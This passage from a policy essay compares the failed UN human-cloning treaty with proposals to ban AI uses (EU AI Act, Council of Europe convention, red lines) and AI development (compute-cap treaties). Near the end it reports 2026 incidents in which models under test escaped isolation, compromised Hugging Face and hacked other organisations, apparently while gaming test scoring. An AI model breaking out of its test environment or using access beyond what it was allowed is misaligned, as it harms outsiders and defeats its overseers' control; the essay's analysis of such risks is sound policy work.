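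A treaty becomes possible if either bloc moves "no treaty" from second place to last. If the broad bloc makes this change, both blocs prefer a narrow ban to no treaty and can agree on one. If the narrow bloc makes it, they can agree on a broad ban. No other single change in either bloc's ranking would be enough, because each bloc's consent depends only on whether it prefers the proposed ban to no treaty.

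If both blocs rank no treaty last, both would prefer either ban to none, but they would still disagree about which to choose. Each would then have a reason to pretend that it could accept having no treaty. Robert George, a Princeton bioethicist who advised the US mission, told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute looked like "a game of chicken". In that game, both drivers fear a crash more than giving way. But George also said that the broad side would rather tolerate some human clones than permit an industry of embryo destruction. If he was right, the broad side was not playing chicken, because it preferred no treaty to a narrow ban.

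Their behaviour suggests that he was right, at least about Washington. The United States worked to delay a narrow ban in 2002. When the treaty effort collapsed in 2004, a State Department spokesman called it "a moderate success" that the UN had not endorsed cloning. On the other side, Britain's refusal to sign a broad ban is good evidence that it preferred no treaty, although other members of its bloc may have been more flexible.

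The model can also explain why the promise of a second treaty did not persuade the broad bloc. Suppose, with made-up values, that this bloc values a broad ban at 10, no treaty at 4 and a narrow ban at 0. If it holds out, it expects a 10 percent chance of eventually winning a broad ban and a 90 percent chance of no treaty, so holding out is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Accepting a narrow ban now is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that states later widen it. The bloc should therefore accept only if that chance is above 46 percent, which nobody at the United Nations could credibly promise.

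### Where the model simplifies the record

The OIC belonged to neither bloc. Its members disagreed about research cloning, and the organisation mostly wanted a text everyone could accept, or else more time. Arsanjani explains that this strategy was safe because it kept the OIC from offending powerful friends on either side, and that insisting on consensus strengthened its position in separate talks on nuclear terrorism. In 2003 the OIC's wish for delay decided the outcome.

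A state's preferences can change, as Spain's did. Spain sponsored the 2001 resolution, then introduced the broad draft in 2002 and spoke against delay in 2003. Early on, its delegate argued that the Franco-German position contradicted a European convention, according to C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*. Spain dropped out as a sponsor in 2004, after a socialist government took office. It abstained in the committee vote of February 2005, and in March it voted against the declaration and said that it favoured therapeutic cloning, according to a United Nations press release. Arsanjani suggests that the new government's more relaxed policy on stem cells could explain the change. Spain's switch was not enough to produce a treaty, but a similar change in Washington might have been, so supporters of a narrow ban had some reason to wait for the American election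 of 2004.

The table also makes the blocs look more uniform than they were. Austria banned all cloning at home and was willing to accept either a broad treaty immediately or a narrow one followed by a broad one. Germany and Switzerland had supported narrow drafts but voted for the declaration. The United States backed a text that was tougher than its own law, as the Washington Times (2003) noted. It had no national ban on human cloning because the Bush administration lacked the votes in the Senate.

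Another assumption of the model is that both blocs had to consent. The Sixth Committee could decide by majority, unlike disarmament bodies that require consensus, so one bloc could have started negotiations over the other's objections. But a vote could not make the losing states ratify the resulting treaty.

A treaty can sometimes avoid such a choice by leaving a word undefined. The Council of Europe did this in a 1998 protocol that prohibits creating "a human being genetically identical to another human being" but lets national law define "human being". Some delegates suggested similar wording at the United Nations, but supporters of a broad ban rejected it. European opponents of research cloning may have found the protocol's wording easier to accept because the protocol is part of a wider convention that already prohibits creating human embryos for research.

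### What restrained reproductive cloning

There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. The declaration probably did little to prevent one, since it was not binding and many governments immediately announced that it would not affect their policies. National laws against reproductive cloning mattered more, and many were older than the declaration. British members of parliament had voted three to one in 2001 to ban reproductive cloning and permit research cloning. Switzerland's constitution forbade reproductive cloning, and Finland made it a crime. Canada banned all human cloning in 2004, and France completed its own ban that year.

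These laws did not cover every country, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The procedure was also unreliable and dangerous. Delegates on both sides mentioned cloned animals born with severe deformities, and a doctor who tried to clone a human could expect dead or disabled children and public disgust. Few people wanted a cloned child enough to take those risks. The United States had no national ban when the talks failed, yet no cloned child was born there, which suggests that these other restraints were important. It is hard to tell how much a treaty would have added.

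### How far the case applies to AI

The same AI model can help both doctors and criminals, much as a cloned embryo could be used for research or reproduction. The argument about control is stronger for AI, because a person needs little more than a copy of an unrestricted model to misuse it, while misusing a cloned embryo requires a clinic and a pregnancy.

The argument about authorisation is weaker for AI, because most people who want to stop the development of the most capable systems object to what those systems might do. They do not usually think that training a model is wrong in itself, whereas opponents of research cloning thought it was wrong to create an embryo in order to destroy it. They can therefore support a ban on some uses of AI as a partial gain, unless they expect it to reduce the political pressure for a wider ban. This makes a partial agreement easier to imagine for AI than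 for cloning. Arsanjani attributes much of the difficulty over cloning to the religious character of the debate. Religion is less prominent in the debate about AI.

In other respects, AI is harder to prohibit. No government at the United Nations wanted cloned babies, but many want AI for their armies and police, so even a narrow prohibition would require some of them to give up something they value. Weak demand also helped to prevent reproductive cloning after the treaty failed. Demand for more capable AI is very strong, and a developer who succeeds can expect profit and prestige, so governments have much less reason to think they can do without a treaty.

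## Prohibiting particular uses of AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed prohibition on particular uses of AI now in force. The Act is a regulation, not a treaty, but it applies in 27 countries, so it gives a good idea of what an international list of forbidden uses might contain.

### The European Union's list

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that it covers practices that nobody can use without endangering fundamental rights and the Union's values. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu has eight prohibitions. With some detail left out, they forbid AI systems that:

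- manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques and are likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty with similar results
- score people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment
- predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a personality assessment or profile
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
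- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions.

For the first seven, Article 5 forbids selling the system, putting it into service and using it. For the last, it forbids only use, so it does not stop a company from selling live facial recognition to the police. The police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They need permission from a court or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

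The Act also has two broad exemptions. It does not apply to systems made solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although trials in real-world conditions are not exempt. It also excludes military, defence and national security uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the role of public international law in military matters. This exclusion depends on what a system is used for, so the Act may forbid a police force to use a system but not apply to an intelligence agency that buys the same one.

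In July 2026 the EU added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). One covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

These bans are intricate because almost any capable image generator could produce such material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. A company breaks it by supplying a system intended for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images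 of any kind. But the rule on supply can influence how they build a model, because the possible safeguards listed in the regulation include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which developers do before release.

The same Act puts separate duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the list of annexes published by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, developers of these models must keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build products on them. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it has further criteria for identifying such models. Their developers must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties do not prohibit training a model, but they show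 that European legislators did not think a list of uses was enough.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention requires parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. The convention does not list forbidden uses. Article 16 requires each party only to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, and leaves the decision to that party. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, overstates this by describing the convention as including a moratorium on AI incompatible with human rights.

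The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States wanted the convention to cover governments and let each party decide whether to extend it to business, while the European Union wanted companies included. Under the compromise in Article 3, the obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the same obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Two parties can therefore both comply while treating the same product very differently.

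The convention doesn't cover defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Civil society groups objected that these exemptions and the flexible rule for companies would leave out much of the AI that threatens human rights. Research is exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exception for testing is sensible, because a trial of face recognition on a crowd affects the people in it.

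The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A signatory has no duty to carry out the convention's rules until it ratifies.

### Red lines for uses and red lines for behaviours

Other proposals would go further and set "red lines", uses or behaviours of AI that their proposers want prohibited everywhere. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It lists five things that no AI system should do:

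- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds. They also wanted developers to have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the limits.

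The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was published in September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. It asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state, Nobel laureates and a co-founder of OpenAI. The text does not specify any red lines, but the campaign's website gives examples. Some are uses of AI by people, such as running mass surveillance or giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others are behaviours of the system, such as copying itself.

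The same danger can often lead to a ban on particular uses of AI or a ban on developing the technology. Some of the table's wording is adapted from the article on the OECD's website.

| Subject | Rule on use | Rule on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No one shall use AI for mass surveillance of public places. | A system shall be unable to carry out public surveillance, whoever asks. |
| Impersonation | No one shall direct an AI system to impersonate a person. | A system shall never claim to be human. |
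| Biological weapons | No one shall use AI to make a biological weapon. | A system shall refuse every request for help with one. |
| Self-copying | No one shall order an AI system to copy itself without authorisation. | A system shall not copy itself without human approval. |

A rule on how people use AI restrains a person who can understand it and fear punishment, while a rule on how AI behaves requires developers to build systems that comply even when users don't want them to. A rule on AI behaviour may also stop harmless activity. The OECD article accepts that an AI agent should refuse to monitor a street even for a user with a legitimate security reason, because such a rule has no exception for good purposes.

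In the last row, the rule on use does not cover most of the danger. If a system copies itself to another computer without being asked, no user has broken a rule. The operator can restrict the system's network access and monitor it, but whether it tends to attempt such copying depends largely on its training. It could also try this during a company's internal tests, before there is any use for a treaty to forbid. Developers would also have to deal with deception while building a system, because a deceptive system can defeat later tests.

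The *Global Call*'s examples mix rules about what people do with AI, how AI systems behave and which systems may be developed. Its group of behaviours includes the uncontrolled release of hacking agents, which is an act by a person. Two other examples would prohibit developing systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that nobody could shut down immediately after losing control. This mix probably helped the call attract signatures, because people worried about surveillance and people worried about runaway AI could both support it. Governments drafting a treaty would have to choose between these kinds of rule, and prohibiting development would place a much greater burden on the countries with leading developers.

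### The deadline of the end of 2026

The campaign's plan was more modest than its demand. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. It then hoped that, by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would announce them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have been starting treaty talks at the end of 2026, with no enforcement mechanisms in place.

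Organisers reported in mid-2026 that the same six risks came up at each of the six workshops they had held in five countries: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence of agreement, since the participants chose to attend and it is much easier to agree on headings than on definitions. The campaign also cites the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning as a precedent for cooperation, although states settled for that declaration because they could not agree on a treaty.

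Some officials took up the idea. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). But that month President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November Secretary-General Guterres requested a framework on AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), in effect proposing a later deadline for something less specific than red lines. His separate 2026 deadline for opening negotiations on autonomous weapons had also just been missed (Los Angeles Times).

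### The argument for prohibiting uses

The missed deadline says little about whether use bans are a good idea. The case for them has four premises:

1. The harms of AI arise in particular applications.
2. Its benefits come from the general technology.
3. Harmful uses are easier to define than dangerous technology.
4. Law already regulates conduct, so courts and regulators know how to enforce such rules.

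If all four are true, states should prohibit the harmful uses of AI without restricting its development. Doing so would prevent most of the harm and give up little.

The first premise fits many familiar harms. An image generator can restore an old photograph or make a fake nude of a classmate, and only the second use is harmful. The premise fits much less well when a system malfunctions in a permitted use or when its developer loses control of it, which is the main concern of those who support development bans. Even when misuse is deliberate, legislators can only list the applications they have thought of. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its ban on fake intimate images applies only from December 2026, after tools for making them had come into widespread use.

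Supporters can reply that legislators can update a list of prohibited uses as they learn more. The EU AI Act requires regular review of the prohibitions in Article 5, and states could add uses to a treaty in the same way. But the EU can amend its law without every member's agreement, whereas a treaty amendment often binds only the states that accept it. A treaty list would probably fall further behind new uses of AI than the EU's list, unless the parties let a majority extend it.

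The second premise explains why the EU left image generation lawful. The EU mentions medical simulations and programs for trying on clothes as legitimate uses that may show a naked body, and a ban on the underlying capability would have ended these too. The best objection is that a development ban need not cover the whole technology. If a treaty stopped only models more capable than today's, people would keep all the benefits they now have. They would lose future benefits, which could be very large, and nobody can say in advance which medicines or discoveries would be among them. A supporter of use bans can reasonably ask for strong evidence of danger before giving those up. How strong that evidence should be depends on whether people could recover from a mistake.

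The third premise is true of some uses. A ban on making intimate images of people without their consent is easy to understand, and it won't become obsolete when chips improve, as a compute threshold might. But the EU's ban on manipulation applies only if a system "materially" distorts behaviour by "appreciably" impairing a person's ability to decide, and causes or is likely to cause "significant" harm. An advertiser may well be unsure what that forbids. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* discuss lawful persuasion, which falls outside the ban. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that these guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

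Some behaviours are also easier to define than some uses. The OECD article contrasts self-copying, which involves identifiable actions, with power-seeking, where a harmful attempt is hard to distinguish from a system's ordinary effort to get resources for its task. Defenders of use bans can answer that courts routinely apply words such as "reasonable" and make them clearer over time. That works in the EU, where one court has the final say, but most treaties have no such court, and governments interpret them in their own favour. A treaty should therefore list only uses that it can describe about as simply as "no gas", and leave practices such as manipulation to national law.

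One could reply to the fourth premise that no treaty is needed. Fraud, blackmail and murder are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI, and Baker notes that human rights law and the laws of war already restrict what governments may do with it. A special ban could even have odd results, such as making something illegal with AI that remained legal with a spreadsheet. On this view, states should enforce the laws they have and fill gaps as they find them.

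For crimes that every country already punishes, this argument is probably right about offenders, but it is less convincing about suppliers. European criminal law already covered much of the conduct in the two new prohibitions, but the amendment also restrains companies that sell a tool without adequate safeguards. One such company can equip thousands of offenders, and it is much easier to find than they are. A supplier can also escape a national law by moving to a country that has no such rule, and a treaty would help most with this problem.

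Enforcement through ordinary law fails when the offender is the government. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude defence, and neither restrains security agencies much. The EU leaves military AI to international law, but states have so far failed to agree on new rules there. Defenders of these texts could reply that governments would not have accepted them without the exemptions, and that a ban still protects people from companies, employers and most police. That protection is worth having, but a treaty against mass surveillance that exempted national security would not bind the agencies most likely to conduct it.

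### A hard case: social scoring

Article 5 forbids scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

Suppose a city housing office uses an AI system to rank applicants and turns a family down because the father often returned library books late. That is almost certainly illegal, since borrowing books has nothing to do with housing. If a bank refuses him a loan because he missed payments on his last one, the context is the same and the response is proportionate. A harder case is a welfare office that checks his claim for fraud because he has paid his electricity bills late. The bills might be relevant to his finances, but many honest people pay late because they are poor. A court would have to decide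 whether the two contexts are related and whether an investigation is a fair response.

Use bans are best suited to this kind of harm. A ban on development would not help, because the housing office, the bank and the welfare office could all use the same ordinary software, and a treaty could not forbid it without forbidding most statistics. The wrong is in the decision, and the institution that made it can be located, keeps records and can reverse it. Victims usually know that they have lost a flat or a benefit, though they may need a right to an explanation to learn why.

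An international ban on social scoring would be harder to achieve than the idea's popularity suggests. The *Global Call* notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. The recommendation is not binding, and a government that rates its citizens can call the practice credit assessment or crime prevention. Other states could complain, but they would have less reason to press the matter than if the practice threatened them, because it would harm that government's own citizens.

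### A hard case: a chatbot that gives weapons advice

A public chatbot that explained how to make a biological weapon would not clearly fall under any of Article 5's prohibitions, including the new ones. Since a ban on asking for such help would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, the useful target is the company that supplies the chatbot. The EU's rule on intimate images suggests how a treaty might reach it. An illustrative clause could read:

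> Each party shall prohibit the supply of an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly give substantial help in making a biological or chemical weapon, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards against doing so.

This improves on a ban that applies only to users because it gives the company a reason to test the system, train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and fix failures that people report. It also does not restrict the chatbot's other uses.

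It is difficult to define adequate safeguards. The EU accepts measures that match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the harm. If safeguards defeat 99.9 percent of 10,000 attempts in a year, ten will succeed. When the attempts are to make fake intimate images, the safeguards have spared thousands of people and the law can help the other victims, but ten successes may be far too many if each one provides usable guidance for a biological weapon. People also search deliberately for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, so the attempts would not be random. The article on the OECD's website concludes that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given red line.

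Open-weight models cause a further problem because the European rule concerns what a system can do without significant technical modification, and someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. If such retraining counts as a significant modification, a company may comply with the rule even though a skilled user can remove its model's safeguards. If it does not, the rule might prevent the release of any open model with the dangerous knowledge.

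A government that could not tolerate even a few failures would have to require more than safeguards. It could make companies keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or show before release that the model lacks the capability. Either requirement would bring a rule about supply close to a restriction on development.

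## Prohibiting the development of the most capable AI

Most supporters of a prohibition on AI development want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability. Nobody is known to have built such a system, so a treaty against it has to restrict current work that might lead to one. The most detailed draft treaties restrict how much compute a training run can use.

### Four texts

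In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would limit AI systems to 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. States would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above that limit. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. Another clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they need.

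In October 2025 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed a much shorter appeal. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centres from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes the demand. The appeal sets no threshold and proposes no means of enforcement, which probably made it easier to sign.

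A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a treaty text that they have since revised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had made real progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

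The fourth text is a bill for a national law, proposed in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause "advanced" AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, according to a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that the bill has little chance in the present Congress.

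| Text | Meaning of superintelligence | Limits short of superintelligence | When the ban could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | AI that outperforms people in most or all domains | 10²⁴ FLOP, for possession and use as well as development; human-level AI | When an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| October 2025 appeal | No definition in the demand itself | None | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
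| Scher and colleagues | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for post-training, and some research | Perhaps after years of success in alignment research and agreement that its methods work |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that outperforms people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A pause on advanced AI | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends when federal rules and reviews are in place |

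The bill's definition changed within three weeks. According to a summary in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the version Sanders announced on 3 September covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance over a broad range of domains or tasks, or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. This definition might have covered chatbots already on sale. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

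The newer wording is narrower but still leaves a court much to decide. Suppose a model outperforms the average adult in 60 percent of the domains on an agreed list, and leading experts in 10 percent. It is a superintelligence if "human" means an ordinary person, but far from one if "human" means an expert.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers could carry out any training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned would have to notify a new Coalition Technical Body in advance and supply the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run later if the model showed worrying behaviour.

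Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, but the United States or China could veto any exception.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, mainly to restrict changes to models that predate the treaty. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have openly published weights, so states could not realistically stop people from using them, but could try to stop anyone from making them much more capable. The limit applies to each run, so negotiators would have to decide whether to let developers get around it with several smaller runs in succession. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a series, but only if each run was above 10²² FLOP.

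Under the MIRI draft, the parties must also assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it is unauthorised and violates the limits on training. Suppose a company secretly trains a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A general purpose criterion would let the company defend itself by showing that it only wanted to sell translations, but under the draft the size of the run and the lack of permission would be enough for the parties to assume it was pursuing superintelligence.

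This avoids the arguments about intent that have troubled the Biological Weapons Convention, but it makes mistakes more dangerous. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty would let states respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, limited cyber or military attacks. The presumption could supply much of that evidence. States would have to minimise collateral harm and explain their reasons publicly, and the United States and China would review any attack, but a government could still be attacked over a model that posed no threat.

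### How large a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is

The compute in a training run is about 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often words or parts of words. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens of data therefore needs

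6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer could use the same total compute to train a model of 7 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens, so the cap does not separately limit model size or the amount of data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP allows about 240 billion more tokens. That is plenty to update what the model knows and might be enough to give it new abilities.

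The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is small compared with what the leading companies use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 20 times the cap, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the cap. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its low training cost, used about 3 × 10²⁴ and would also have been illegal. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the cap in about 35 hours.

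The cap is still far above what a hobbyist could manage. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft would therefore let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

The two drafts use the same cap but count operations differently. Miotti's text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, which use 32 binary digits to represent each number. Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers to save time, so a company could claim that few of its operations counted. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations in any format, whichever is higher.

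### How better algorithms erode the cap

A fixed compute threshold weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is r, a run that needs C FLOP today will fit under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap after log(C ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log(r) years. The table also includes two faster rates.

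| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until work that needs 10²⁵ FLOP fits under the cap | Time until work that needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP fits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

At the fastest rate, developers could lawfully build a model as capable as Grok 4 from scratch about 18 months after the treaty took effect. Even at the slowest rate, they could lawfully match the capabilities of models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in less time than many treaties take to enter into force.

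States could respond by lowering the cap. Miotti's treaty would require them to review it at least once a year, and he expected they would need to lower it. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

However, lower thresholds bring smaller computers under the treaty. If the limit on unmonitored chips also had to fall by a factor of three each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about a fifth of one after four years. By MIRI's figures, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so by then the treaty would require monitoring some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

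Progress also comes in jumps. One study found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on its own reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A steady decline in the compute needed would give governments some warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, but a jump of this size might not.

### Why the draft restricts research

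Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but conclude that a cap on training cannot last without it. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
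- designs for more powerful or efficient AI chips.

The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

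Chip design is on the list because efficient chips need less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. The draft also covers AI research outside machine learning, the approach behind current models. Otherwise researchers might switch to an approach that needs too few chips for a compute cap to restrict it.

The research ban and the low cap partly serve the same purpose. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level they think is dangerous today, partly to leave room for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would be equivalent to one of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than was used to train GPT-4. If states could really stop research on algorithms, they would not need such a large margin and could allow bigger models. Otherwise, they would need the margin, but better algorithms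 would use it up. The draft includes both measures because its drafters don't fully trust either. That is reasonable, but it makes the restrictions more burdensome than they would be if either measure worked perfectly.

### The argument for stopping development

The argument for prohibiting development combines three claims: an AI system can do harm before anyone puts it to use, a finished model is hard to recall or contain, and nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. If all three are true, a treaty that prohibits only particular uses may apply too late to prevent the harm. Supporters of a ban on development add that the harm could be human extinction, or something close to it, which would leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

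Several incidents in 2026 support the claim that AI models can cause harm before they are put to use. In late July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during outside evaluations. According to MeriTalk, one of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave the model internet access.

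METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and concluded in August that the models had apparently been trying mainly to work out how the test would be scored. No customer was using them, so a ban on harmful uses by customers would not have applied.

The incidents are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release, which sceptics could once have dismissed as speculation. They are weaker evidence for banning development, because all of them happened during tests of existing models, and Meta's involved a plain mistake in the set-up. Rules on how companies isolate and supervise their tests might have prevented the incidents with much less burden than a cap on training. The argument for a cap depends on the assumption that some future system could escape any test environment, or could do irreparable damage the first time it escaped.

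The claim about finished models is easier to support, because copies of a model are even harder to control than cloned embryos would be, and anyone who has the weights can train the model for a new purpose. Scher and colleagues add that if developers train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, governments will have to control how people run it as well as how they train new models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. This is a reason to act early, and it is strongest for models with published weights.

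Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore choose a compute limit that they think is comfortably below the danger point. A critic could answer that developers have gone past 10²⁴ FLOP dozens of times without a catastrophe, so the danger point must be higher. That is true for the methods those developers used, but their record doesn't show how much higher, and better methods will make the same amount of compute more dangerous. The record does suggest that a cap near the largest existing runs would be nearly as safe at first and much easier for companies to accept, though such a cap would leave less room for error if efficiency improved quickly.

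### Whether an uncertain risk justifies a ban

Many people doubt that the danger is real enough to justify any of this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most gave it a lower chance. All of these estimates are personal judgements about a technology that does not exist, so the researchers had no record of failures to draw on, as an engineer estimating the risk of a reactor accident has for pumps and valves.

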